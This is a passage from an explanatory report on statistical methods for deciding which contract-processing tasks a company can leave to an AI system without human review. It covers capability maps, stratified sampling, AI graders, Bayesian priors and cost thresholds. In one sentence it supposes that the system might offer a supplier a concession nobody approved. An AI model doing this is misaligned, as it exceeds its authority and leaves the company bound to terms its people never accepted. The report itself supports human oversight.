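| German payment terms | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Termination clauses | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 98.7% |
| Redrafting a clause | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 88% | 98.6% |
| Advising whether to sign | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 12% | 78% |
| Emailing the supplier | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 88% | 98.6% |

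In both columns, only payment terms have an error rate below 0.85%. Predicted success is lower for termination clauses because the system more often has to notice that a clause is missing.

The predicted error rate on termination clauses depends on how abilities combine. It is 27% if the weakest ability determines the result and 1.3% if strong abilities compensate for weak ones. The first rule seems more realistic, since being good at finding text does little to help a system that doesn't notice a missing clause. Strong abilities might compensate more in redrafting.

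Small changes in the ratings can also change the predictions a lot. If noticing a missing termination clause is rated level 2 instead of level 3, predicted success under the weakest-ability rule rises from 73% to 95%. Disagreements of this size are common. On the scales that Prunty and colleagues kept, their two AI raters were usually within one level of each other, but on one scale they differed by more than one level for about a quarter of the items.

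### Missing abilities and AI raters

The map has no column for language, so it gives German and English contracts the same predictions even if the system reads German badly. Leaving any ability out of a map has the same effect as assuming that no task needs it.

Real maps have similar gaps. ADeLe covers only text, and only about 300 of its items were usable for estimating how well systems understand other people. The Cambridge battery has few items on long plans, images or tool use. Neither map measures conduct, so the 88% for the email would not include the risk that the system offers a concession nobody approved. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by a co-author of the ADeLe paper, describes an extension to propensities as a future step.

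Developers can add scales to a capability map, and comparing its predictions with results shows where one is needed. If the system does much worse on German contracts than the map predicts, the map is missing a scale. But the company learns this only by testing the system on German contracts, so the map doesn't remove the need for that test.

Another objection is that AI systems rate the demands that other AI systems face. Some of the evidence is reassuring. When DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the average AUROC on withheld benchmarks fell only from 0.75 to 0.74. GPT-4o was still the most predictable model, so its predictability doesn't come from rating its own test. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o tended to fail the items on which its ratings differed from people's. They found almost no relationship on average, though the correlations for individual scales ranged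 from −0.35 to 0.38.

Those checks used benchmark questions, which normally state the problem openly. In a contract, the difficulty may be hidden, as in the clause whose 30 days start only when the company resells the goods. A rater that misses the exception will rate the clause as routine, and the contract system may misread it for the same reason. The map would then give its highest predicted chances of success to clauses the system gets wrong. The company could reduce this risk by having the lawyer rate some clauses herself, starting with those where errors would be expensive.

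### Hard items and rare errors

ADeLe also has too few hard items for the best models. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the battery correctly, and current models are far stronger. Several estimated abilities were already above 5, where the battery had no items to test them. To fit the curves, the team assumed that every model's success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this assumption half of the total weight, so the highest scores depend heavily on a guess.

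The proposed remedy is a second set of rubrics for items at level 5 and above, so that old ratings stay valid while the scale grows. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that the first version predates much more powerful models and has asked other researchers to help build new versions.

Most of the contract company's tasks, though, make low or moderate demands, so more Olympiad problems would be of little use to it. It needs to know whether the system gets 99% or 99.9% of those tasks right. Measuring that takes thousands of easy items with reliable answers, which benchmarks with faulty questions can't provide.

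### When a map goes out of date

A capability map combines ratings of what each task demands with estimates of the system's abilities. The task ratings stay useful until the work changes, because a task such as extracting a payment term requires the same abilities whichever model does it. The company needs to re-estimate the system's abilities whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

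Measuring the abilities again takes fairly little work, because programs can run and grade most of the tests. Zhou and colleagues also cut the set from 16,108 items to 6,179 by removing most of the items whose demands closely matched those of others, and the smaller set gave nearly the same ability profiles. A company could run a set like this after every major update its supplier announces.

The discovered kind of map can expire even when the company changes nothing, since new models in the data can change the factors themselves.

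A change in tools is easier to overlook than a change of model. Prunty and colleagues profiled models without tools, and note that outside software can supply an ability a model lacks. For example, a program that keeps track of objects can help a model that forgets where they are. Tools can also take abilities away. If new PDF software scrambles payment tables, the contract system's score for finding information no longer applies, even though the model has not changed.

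### Testing whether a map improves delegation

A map can predict well without improving decisions. Managers might ignore it, or trust a prediction of 99% so much that they stop checking. Zhou and colleagues tested predictions on benchmark questions, and Prunty and colleagues say their framework still needs to be compared with results from real use. Neither study measured whether overseers delegate better with a map than without one.

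A randomised experiment could measure this. Managers from several companies would see the same record of passed checks and the same list of untested tasks, all from real work, and choose which tasks the system may do without review. One group would decide from that record alone. A second group would also get a single difficulty rating for each task, and a third would get the map's predictions. The system would then do all the tasks, and experts who didn't know the managers' choices would check every result.

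The outcome to compare is the total cost of managers' choices, including both the time needed for review and the losses from errors that get through. Counting only the errors would favour managers who delegate nothing. The group with the difficulty rating is essential because that one number predicted success on new benchmarks nearly as well as 18 scales did, and a company can get it by asking a language model a single question.

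Such an experiment would need about 2,300 unreviewed results in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%. It would need more if errors cluster in particular tasks, as they probably would. The researchers would also have to finish before the model they tested was out of date.

The contract company can run a much smaller test on its own map. It should write down the predicted success rate of 99.3% before the colleague in Munich checks any German contracts. If she then finds errors in three of 60 randomly chosen contracts, the prediction is almost certainly too high, because a system that reliable would get three or more wrong less than 1% of the time. The company should then check whether the errors come from the language or from the scans, and add the missing ability to the map before using the map for another task.

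## Sampling designs for checking newly delegated tasks

Checking 60 German contracts takes time that staff could spend checking termination clauses or emails. Suppose the system drafts results for all five candidate tasks, and staff can check 300 of those results this month. How the company divides those checks among the tasks determines which failures it is likely to find.

### Random and stratified samples

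The simplest design puts all the results into one pool and picks 300 at random. The share of errors in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the share in the pool, and if all 300 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. But this bound applies to the mix of tasks, not to each task. If redrafting makes up 1% of the work and the system always fails at it, the chance that the sample contains no redrafted clause, and so misses the problem, is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the system fails at half of the redrafting, the chance of seeing no failure rises to 22%.

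*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) tested this on programs that a language model had written to imitate an environment. Sixty of the programs lacked a rare rule because the examples the model worked from did not include it. When checked on a fresh random sample, 35 of the 60 failed and 25 passed. A program failed exactly when its sample included a case of the rare rule.

Stratified sampling avoids this by treating each task as a separate group, or stratum. With 60 checks on each of the five tasks, the company is certain to notice a task that always fails. Any task with 60 clean checks gets a bound of 4.9%, which is looser than the 1% for the pool. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, but the chance that at least one of the five is wrong could be as high as 23%. To be 95% sure of all five at once, the company would have to accept a bound of 7.4% on each.

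Equal shares are not the only option. Proportional allocation gives each task checks according to its volume, so redrafting would get three of the 300. Three checks would expose a task that always fails, but three clean ones would leave a bound of 63%. Neyman allocation also takes into account how much results vary within each task:

checks on task h ∝ N_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h))

Here N_h is the number of results and p_h is the error rate, which the company has to guess beforehand. For two tasks of equal volume with error rates of 1% and 20%, the formula assigns 60 of the 300 checks to the first task and 240 to the second.

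That division gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate, but the company has to decide about each task separately. A few checks would show that a task with a 20% error rate still needs review. The company would learn more by using most of the 240 checks on the task that might not need review.

### Inspection rules from manufacturing

Manufacturers have long had rules for reducing inspection after good results. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch, or lot, and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) starts every product on normal inspection and then follows these rules:

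| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten lots in a row pass with few defects in total, and production is steady |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to stopped | Five lots fail during tightened inspection |

After a stop, inspection resumes only once the producer has corrected the cause, and then at the tightened level. The department cancelled this standard in 2008, according to an editor's note on Yeung's *MIL-STD-105E Sample Size* (2004), but the international equivalent is current. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds skip-lot inspection, in which randomly chosen lots from a qualifying producer can go uninspected. ISO says the standard also suits records and administrative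 procedures, so a week's extracted payment terms could count as a lot.

The rules relax checking in steps and tighten it quickly, which suits an overseer too. If the company checks 20 contracts a week and finds no errors for ten weeks, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.5%. That is a good reason to check fewer contracts but not to stop, because unreviewed extraction requires an error rate below about 0.85%.

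Passing inspection is weaker evidence of a lot's quality than it sounds. Manufacturers choose an acceptance quality limit, the worst average defect rate they consider satisfactory, and design the plan so that lots at that level usually pass. One plan from US regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, sets the limit at 0.25 defects per hundred containers. The inspector examines 500 containers and accepts the lot if they have three or fewer defects. A lot with 0.85 defects per hundred would still pass about 39% of the time.

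Several of the assumptions behind these rules also fail for AI. ISO intends its standard for a series of lots made by one producer using one process, and tells users to treat different processes separately. The contract system resembles a single producer, but extracting a date and writing an email are different processes for this purpose. Under the factory rules, good results on payment terms can therefore justify relaxing inspection of payment terms, but not of emails.

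The Department of Defense also assumes a stable environment. The rules are good at catching gradual wear in a machine, but an AI supplier can replace the model overnight, after ten good weeks have put the system on reduced inspection. The company can adapt the rules by treating every update as irregular production and returning to normal inspection.

Finally, a factory can hold back a batch until the inspector accepts it. The company can do this with spreadsheets and draft emails, but not with emails the system has already sent.

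### Checking the riskiest work first

If the lawyer checks contracts at random, she will spend most of her time on routine ones. She could instead check mostly contracts that a capability map or an AI grader predicts the system will get wrong. She would find more errors this way, but the raw error rate in her sample would be higher than the rate across all the contracts.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 contracts look risky. The lawyer checks 50 of those and finds five errors, then checks 45 of the 900 routine contracts and finds none. The raw error rate is 5 in 95, or 5.3%. To correct it, she divides each error by the chance that its contract had of being chosen:

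estimated error rate = (1/N) · Σ (error_i / π_i)

Here error_i is 1 if a checked contract contains an error and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the contract's chance of selection. Each of the five contracts with errors had a one-half chance of selection and so counts as two, which gives an estimate of 10 errors in 1,000 contracts, or 1%.

Even with this correction, sampling by risk is a poor way to show that errors are rare, though it is good for finding them. A routine contract had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so a single error found among the routine contracts would count as 20 and triple the estimate to 3%. If all 95 checks had found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for the whole pool would be about 5.8%, compared with 3.1% for 95 purely random checks, because the errors might all be among the lightly checked routine contracts.

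Active testing automates the choice. A cheaper model, called the surrogate, predicts which answers the tested model is likely to get wrong, and the tester labels those more often. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, corrected for this by multiplying the loss on each item by a weight:

v_m = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1)

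N is the size of the pool, M is the number of items to label, and q_m is the chance of choosing the m-th item from those still in the pool. Under uniform random selection, every weight is 1. With 60 items to label from a pool of 1,000, the first item's weight is about 0.25 if it was five times as likely to be chosen as under uniform selection, and about 4.8 if it was a fifth as likely.

The method typically reduced estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. It worked well even with a surrogate a tenth the size of the tested model, and clearly failed only on a dataset with many wrong labels. The team also developed a way to judge the estimate's precision from a single run, but its 95% intervals contained the true error only 88% of the time.

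The models in that study were small or old, and they only had to choose from a few labels. For models that wrote out their answers, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that weighting individual items did no better than random sampling on four benchmarks. When the surrogate was confident about an item that was hard for the tested model, the item got a small chance of selection and a very large weight, which made the estimate unstable.

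Their alternative uses the surrogate only to form strata. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method measures how far its answers differ in meaning. Questions on which all ten agree form one stratum, and the rest go into four others by degree of disagreement. A version of Neyman allocation then sets the number of random checks in each:

checks on stratum h ∝ N_h · (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75)

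In this formula, p_h is the surrogate's average agreement with itself, used in place of the unknown error rate. The 0.75 prevents the method from sampling a stratum too little just because the surrogate's confidence there is high.

Liu and colleagues' method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision, with an average of 23% fewer. When they tested GPT-5.4 on graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 chosen at random. Allocating labels better across strata could add little. In one comparison, the method reduced squared error by 16%, and an ideal allocation based on the true variation in each stratum would have reduced it by 17%.

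A 23% saving would be useful for redrafting, where the company wants to know the average quality. It doesn't apply to the number of clean checks the company needs before it stops reviewing payment terms. If routine contracts could contain undetected errors, the company needs to check them, however it allocates its checks.

Risk-based checks are still useful if the company counts them separately from random ones. *CARE* (2026) describes an inspection system for customer-service agents that gives each type of check its own queue and denominator. This prevents anyone from reporting the error rate among suspicious cases as the rate for all cases.

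### Combining AI graders with human checks

An AI grader could check all of the system's results, but it makes mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human checks to estimate those mistakes and subtract them:

estimated error rate = grader's rate on all results + average of (human verdict − grader's verdict) on the results people checked

Suppose the grader flags 3% of 3,000 extracted payment terms, and the lawyer rechecks a random 300 of the 3,000. The grader had flagged nine of these 300, but she finds errors in only three. The grader's error rate is therefore 2 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 1%.

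This correction is needed even when the grader and human agree closely. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons between equally good systems. In one case with pass/fail scores, the grader's agreement with people was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Uncorrected tests found a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. This happens when the grader's few mistakes all favour one side, such as the system that writes longer answers.

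How much human work the grader saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and people's. For n human checks among N graded results, the number of human checks that would be equally informative is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Arawjo found that using the grader was like having about 1.5 times as many human checks at ρ² = 0.4 and about 2.3 times as many at 0.6. Below 0.2, the gain was too small to justify the effort. He recommends at least 30 human checks, and never fewer than 15, and insists that people choose the items to check at random. They should also not use those items to improve the grader, since it would then look more accurate than it is.

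Using the grader can even give worse results than human checks alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the method does better only if the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of human checks.

A high correlation is hard to reach when errors are rare. Suppose the contract system gets 1% of payment terms wrong, and the grader catches 90% of those errors but also flags 1% of correct results. The grader agrees with the lawyer 98.9% of the time, yet ρ² is only 0.42, and her 300 checks are as informative as about 484 without the grader. If the grader flags 5% of correct results, agreement is still 95%, but ρ² drops to 0.13 and the grader is hardly worth using.

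An AI grader can often disagree with people on matters of taste. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between two chatbot answers in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. A grader with that level of agreement would be little help in judging whether an email to a supplier has the right tone.

The method is also unreliable when the lawyer and the grader agree on every item she checks. The correction is then zero and the grader looks perfect, however few items there were. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to the human sample, one in each direction, so that the calculation allows for some error. If the company doesn't do this, it should go back to the ordinary error bound.

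Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how often to pay for the expensive check. If every result has the same chance of an expensive check, the best rate is

√((c_g/c_h) · MSE/(Var − MSE))

The ratio c_g/c_h is the cost of the cheap check divided by the cost of the expensive one. MSE is the cheap grader's average squared error, and Var is the variance of the expensive verdicts. If the system fails a task half the time, Var is 0.25. If the grader is also wrong 10% of the time and costs a hundredth as much as the lawyer, the lawyer should check about 8% of the results.

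This formula gives a very different answer when errors are rare. If the system errs 1% of the time, Var is 0.0099, so a grader that is wrong 2% of the time has an MSE of 0.02, which is larger than Var. The formula's rule is then to ignore the grader and have the lawyer check everything. The correlation-based version is less strict because it can give the grader partial weight.

Evaluators can also request the expensive check more often where the grader seems unsure. On one dataset, Angelopoulos and colleagues reached the same precision this way with about 40% of the usual budget. But both raters in that test were AI models, so the result doesn't show how much human time the method saves. Gains are also smaller for pass/fail verdicts.

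### Counting checks on one task towards another

None of these designs uses what the company already knows from the audited task, but Bayesian methods can. The company expresses its belief about the new task's error rate as a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b act roughly like counts of past errors and past clean results. After checking n results and finding e errors, it updates the distribution to Beta(a + e, b + n − e).

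Beta(1, 1) is a flat prior, which treats every error rate as equally likely. With a = 1 and no errors in n checks, the probability that the error rate is above 1% is 0.99^(b + n). This falls below 5% when b + n reaches 299. A flat prior therefore needs 298 clean checks, but a Beta(1, 100) prior needs only 199.

Beta(1, 100) is the result of starting from a flat prior and seeing 99 clean results. Using it for a new task means counting 99 clean checks on the old task as if they were checks on the new one. If the tasks aren't related, those 99 checks are no evidence about the new task, and the 199 checks actually run on it support an error bound no tighter than 1.5%. A new task with a true error rate of 1.5% would pass 199 checks about 5% of the time and 298 checks about 1% of the time.

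The company can count each old check as a fraction of a new one. Its 60 clean contracts would reduce the required checks from 298 to 238 at full weight, or to 268 at half weight. So even on generous assumptions, counting old checks saves little work until the audited task has a long record.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* derives the discount from how similar the user believes the tasks to be. A check on one task reduces the uncertainty about another in proportion to the square of that similarity. If a check removes 80% of the uncertainty about its own task, it removes 65% of the uncertainty about a task with a similarity of 0.9, 20% if the similarity is 0.5, and none if it is zero.

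The mathematics doesn't provide these similarities. Managers who think all paperwork is alike will choose high values and persuade themselves that they need few checks.

Hedging only partly solves this. Suppose the company gives equal weight to the flat prior and to Beta(1, 100). It then needs 201 clean checks, only two more than with Beta(1, 100) alone, because each clean result makes the optimistic prior more plausible. This hedge protects against a neighbouring task that the system often fails, since errors would soon appear, but it gives little protection against one with a 1.5% error rate. The company should therefore choose the discount before it sees any results, and borrow only where it has separate evidence that the tasks are related.

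### Looking at the results as they come in

Staff will look at the results before all the checks are done. This does no harm if the company approves the task only after 299 checks without an error, because an early look can end the test but can't lead to early approval. An upper bound of 1% on the error rate takes 299 checks with no errors, 473 with one or 628 with two. If the company accepts any of these results, it would approve a system with an error rate of exactly 1% about 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. As *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out, standard confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

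An e-value allows repeated looks at the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against a claim, in a game that is fair if the claim is true. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines it formally as a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true.

The company could bet against the claim that the error rate is at least 1%. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the true rate is 0.2%. Each clean check multiplies its winnings by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each error multiplies them by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the claim is true, the winnings have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. The company can therefore look at its winnings after every check and approve the task as soon as they reach 20.

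This takes 373 clean checks, and each error adds about 200 more. A fixed plan that allows no errors needs only 299. With the extra 74 checks, the test can continue after an error, and staff don't have to decide in advance when to stop.

E-values can also let the tester choose the next item based on earlier results. This is useful because common advice for testing AI products is to assemble 10 to 50 cases that cover unusual inputs and known types of failure, according to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026). But the guarantee covers only the claim that the tester bets against. If the lawyer chooses only difficult contracts, her winnings are evidence about difficult contracts, not necessarily about others.

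Combining methods takes extra care because most uses of prediction-powered inference in AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't affect which items people check, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Newer versions relax this assumption.

### When to restart the count

After a change of model, prompt or tool, the company can run the new version on the contracts the lawyer has already checked and automatically compare its answers with the right ones. If she originally chose those contracts at random and nobody used them to adjust the new version, this gives a full new count with almost no human work. Rerunning the contracts is usually better than treating the old version as a neighbour of the new one and giving its checks less weight.

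Frequent updates create another problem, because if each new version has a 5% chance of passing when it shouldn't, a bad one will eventually get through. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses this for AI systems that analyse data such as drug studies, by dividing one fixed allowance for mistakes among all future updates. The contract company could allow 2.5% for the first version and halve the allowance for each update. The first version would then need 368 clean checks for a 1% bound, and each update would need 69 more than the version before it. Most of these checks can be automatic comparisons with stored answers.

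The count can also need a restart when nobody has announced a change. Suppose the company now bets that the error rate has risen from 0.2% to 5%, with an alarm when its winnings reach 20. Each clean check reduces the winnings by about 5%, and each error multiplies them by 25. After 200 clean checks, the winnings are so small that it would take four errors in a row to set off the alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which monitors models that predict credit risk, uses restarts to detect changes. If the contract company resets its winnings to 1 whenever they fall below that, one error is enough to set off the alarm. But if the error rate stayed at 0.2%, the company would get a false alarm every 500 checks on average.

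False alarms can be far more common than the theory predicts. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real forecasting data through one such detector, and the detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. Responding automatically to alarms also caused damage. The study recommends first counting how often the detector raises an alarm on data known to be good, and checking whether successive results depend on each other. For the company, a batch of contracts from one supplier would be an obvious source of such dependence.

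### Tasks that nobody delegates

An overseer who checks only delegated work never gets evidence about other tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* calls this the abstention trap. It proves that if users learn only from tasks they delegate, and results on one task provide no evidence about distant ones, then improvements on tasks far from those they delegate do not change what they delegate. For example, a company that saw a system fail at German tasks in 2024, and so delegates none, might never discover that the current system succeeds at them.

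The solution is to test some tasks without delegating them. The system can process a German contract while the colleague in Munich does the same work as usual, and the company can compare the results afterwards. A simple strategy in the same model is to next test the task the user is least sure about. This can be dangerous if the system acts on its results, but not if the company only records them.

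### A sampling plan for the contracts

Suppose the company can afford 600 further checks. A person will keep reviewing every redrafted clause, every recommendation and every email for now, so those tasks don't need any of the 600. The reviewers only have to record each verdict. The checks can all go to extraction:

| Work to check | New checks | Bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| English payment terms | 292 | 0.85%, counting the first 60 |
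| German payment terms, digital text | 60 | 4.9% |
| German payment terms, scans | 60 | 4.9% |
| Termination, system reports a clause | 60 | 4.9% |
| Termination, system reports no clause | 60 | 4.9% |
| Extractions that look risky | 68 | None |

Staff choose the items in each of the first five rows at random. If the lawyer picked the original 60 contracts for convenience, they don't count, and the first row needs 352 new checks. Grouping termination results by what the system reported ensures that staff look for both clauses it invented and clauses it missed. An AI grader can pick the 68 risky extractions, which the company records separately.

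The four groups of 60 are for screening. A group with a 5% error rate has a 95% chance of showing at least one error, and one with a 2% error rate has a 70% chance. Staff continue to review any group that shows errors while they look for the cause. Groups with no errors get more checks, because 60 are too few to justify ending review.

Before the first German check, the company decides to count each clean English check as half a check for German digital text, because the method is the same and the language is widely used. If all 352 English checks are clean, the German group needs about 175 checks for a 0.85% bound instead of about 350, which is 115 more than in the first round. The German checks alone would support a bound of only 1.7%, so the 0.85% bound depends on the company being right about the similarity. The company doesn't count English checks toward scans or termination clauses,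 where the earlier evidence gave specific reasons for doubt. If scans are rare, continuing to review them all may take less work than doing 292 more checks.

Once the company stops reviewing a type of extraction, staff still check 20 random results a month. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, they have a 64% chance of finding an error in the first month and an 87% chance within two months. If they find an error, the company reviews every result again until someone has found and corrected the cause. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard for sampling, similarly requires a correction before inspection can go from tightened back to normal. After every update, the company also reruns all the contracts with known answers before using the new version.

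Each quarter, the company also has the system try ten cases from a task the company has never considered delegating, such as French contracts, and compares the results with what staff produced. Ten results without errors leave an upper bound of 26% on the error rate, but they suggest that the task may be worth 60 checks.

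## Rules for deciding what to hand over next

A system that is as accurate on a neighbouring task as on the audited one may still need more review there, because its errors could do more harm or go unnoticed for longer. The fifth premise is that neither is the case. Of the contract company's five candidate tasks, only German payment terms clearly meet this premise, since a wrong term costs about the same in either language and the same accounts department would notice it. For the other four, the company has to work out how accurate the system needs to be.

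### When review costs more than it saves

Let c be the cost of reviewing one result, L the loss from an error that gets through, and p the system's error rate. If review catches every error, reviewing a result costs c, and leaving it unreviewed costs pL on average. The company should skip review when

pL < c, or p < c/L

If reviewing a payment term costs $4 and a missed error costs $200, the threshold is 2%. The 60 clean contracts leave an upper bound of 4.9%, so they are too few, but 149 would bring the bound just below 2%. These are the thresholds for some assumed losses, with review at $4 in every case:

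| Task | Loss per error | Threshold | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms, English or German | $200 | 2% | 149 |
| Termination clauses | $1,000 | 0.4% | 748 |
| Emailing the supplier | $2,000 | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Redrafting a clause | $5,000 | 0.08% | 3,744 |
| Advising whether to sign | $20,000 | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

The company will never collect 15,000 checked recommendations, so a person has to keep reviewing the advice. A review realistically costs more than $4. At $100, the threshold would be 0.5%, and about 600 checks without an error would be enough. Even 600 would be hard to collect, because a bad recommendation to sign a deal can look sound for a year, and the company never learns how the deals it turned down would have gone.

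The 0.85% threshold for extraction used so far corresponds to a loss of about $470 instead of $200. Few companies know this loss to within a factor of two, so it makes sense to try several values. If all 352 English checks in the sampling plan find no errors, the system meets both thresholds.

Comparing the upper bound with the threshold is cautious. After 60 clean contracts, the company should expect an error rate of about 1.6%, by the earlier calculation, which is already below the 2% threshold. If it cared only about average cost, it would stop reviewing now. But the other 89 checks cost only $356, while leaving 10,000 contracts unreviewed would cost $98,000 if the error rate were at the upper bound of 4.9%, compared with $40,000 for reviewing them all. For a task that comes up 100 times a year, the calculation is hardly worth doing, because reviewing everything costs $400.

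Reviewers miss some errors. If the lawyer catches only half of them, her review prevents only half of the losses, so the threshold doubles to 4%. Her clean checks are also weaker evidence, and 149 of them now leave a bound of about 4%. The two effects cancel out, so the number of checks needed stays the same. But the formula only compares reviewing the system's work with not reviewing it. If errors are common and review catches few of them, the formula gives dropping the review as the better option, when the company should instead improve the review or have a person do the work.

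### Errors that are hard to undo or slow to appear

The $200 loss per error is an average. Suppose the accounts department catches half the errors before payment, and a caught error costs $10 while a missed one costs $390. If the company then starts paying suppliers automatically on the day an invoice arrives, the department no longer catches any errors in time. The loss per error rises to $390 and the threshold falls to about 1%, although the extraction task hasn't changed.

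Tomašev and colleagues also use reversibility to decide what should happen after a failure. If the effects are reversible, the software can give the task to another agent automatically. If they aren't and the stakes are high, it should stop the work at once or call a person.

The longer a problem goes unnoticed, the more its errors cost. Suppose the company processes 800 contracts a month and an update raises the error rate from almost zero to 5%. The resulting 40 errors a month would cost $8,000. The 20 random checks a month in the sampling plan would probably reveal the problem within two months. If it went unnoticed for a year, the errors would cost $96,000.

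Termination clauses are worse in this respect. A wrong notice period does no visible harm until the company tries to leave the contract, perhaps three years later, so a lack of complaints before then is almost no evidence that the extractions are right. For errors that surface late, Tomašev and colleagues propose that whoever does the task should put up money in advance and lose reputation if the work turns out to be wrong. The money could compensate the company if an outside firm ran the system, but neither measure would reveal the error any sooner.

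The cost formula also gives the same cost for 100 unrelated errors as for one fault that ruins 100 contracts. A 1% error rate on 10,000 contracts a year means about 100 errors and a loss of $20,000. A 1% chance each year that the system misreads every contract has the same average cost, but a bad year would cost $2 million. No number of clean checks in a good year would reveal that risk. The company can limit it by processing contracts in batches of 500 and checking a few from each batch before anyone uses the rest.

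An AI grader is less useful here if it runs on the same model as the contract system, since it may misread the same clauses. Tomašev and colleagues warn that systems that depend on the same few models are more likely to fail together.

### Reliability in tests and in use

Economist Joshua Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* represents tasks as points on a line. The system has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Its expected squared error is d(X − d)/X at a distance d from one of two neighboring known points that are X apart. This error is zero at the known points, largest midway between them, and X/6 on average.

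Long gaps between known points matter more than short ones because more tasks fall into them. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing the bridge walk 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If the known points lie at random, the average task falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap. A benchmark that takes one task from each gap will then show only half the error users experience, and an organisation that relies on it may adopt a system that does more harm than good.

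The contract company could make this mistake by testing one contract from each of ten suppliers. If the system always fails on one supplier's template, the test shows a 10% error rate. But if that supplier accounts for 40% of the company's contracts, the error rate in actual use is 40%.

The test can also make the system look worse than it is, for example if the difficult supplier sends only 1% of the contracts. In a related paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) finds that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. That may be unusual for ordinary office work, because developers have good reason to train models on common tasks.

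Gans recommends that AI providers report results by category so that each organisation can apply its own weights. Suppose a system gets 1% of standard contracts and 9% of unusual ones wrong. Its error rate would be 1.8% at a company where 10% of contracts are unusual and 3.4% at one where 30% are. With a 2% threshold, only the first company could stop reviewing payment terms. A random sample of a company's own contracts automatically has the right weights.

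In the first model, a worker can also spend resources to find out whether a result is reliable, and discard it if it isn't. Compared with the better of using the system blindly and not using it, such checks are worth most when the system is almost good enough to use blindly. When blind use breaks even, they are worth about a third as much as a flawless result. They are worth less if the system is much worse, because it isn't worth using blindly anyway, or much better, because it produces few results to discard.

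Workers in the model delegate more than their organisation would want, because they save the effort while the organisation suffers the consequences of errors. If the effort saved is worth a quarter of a flawless result, workers accept an average squared error 25% higher than the organisation would. The model leaves out monitoring and blame, which can make workers delegate less. The Anthropic engineers who preferred to delegate work they could easily verify don't seem to have been acting only to save effort.

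An organisation that is too cautious can also fall into the abstention trap, where it never learns that a system has improved at tasks it doesn't delegate. The model suggests testing tasks at the edge of what is known to be safe, because a surprise there also changes expectations about tasks further out. Suppose the company expects a 6% error rate on both English and German scans, and considers the tasks similar enough that its German estimate should move half as far as its English one. It then measures 1% on the English scans. If that measurement removes 80% of its uncertainty about English scans, its estimate falls to 2% for English scans and to 4% for German scans, which it hasn't tested.

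The model also assumes that an update never makes the system worse at any task, so old permissions always stay safe. In practice, updates can make a system worse at some tasks. For example, GPT-6 Astra was worse at presentation than its predecessor.

### How delegation changes the work

An accurate error rate can stop applying once the system takes over, because delegation changes which tasks come up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's "reach" as the range of problems it can get access to, and treats reach separately from the accuracy of the agent's beliefs and from how well its goals match those of the person delegating.

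In one of their examples, Alice and Bob both open a box unless its average payoff is negative. Alice has access to three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob has access to the same three and to two more, with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5. Although they reason identically, Alice earns 0.67 per box on average and Bob earns 1.9. Alice should therefore let Bob choose for her, even if he charges a fee of 1 per box. (The paper uses a score that also counts missed gains as losses, but Bob still comes out ahead.)

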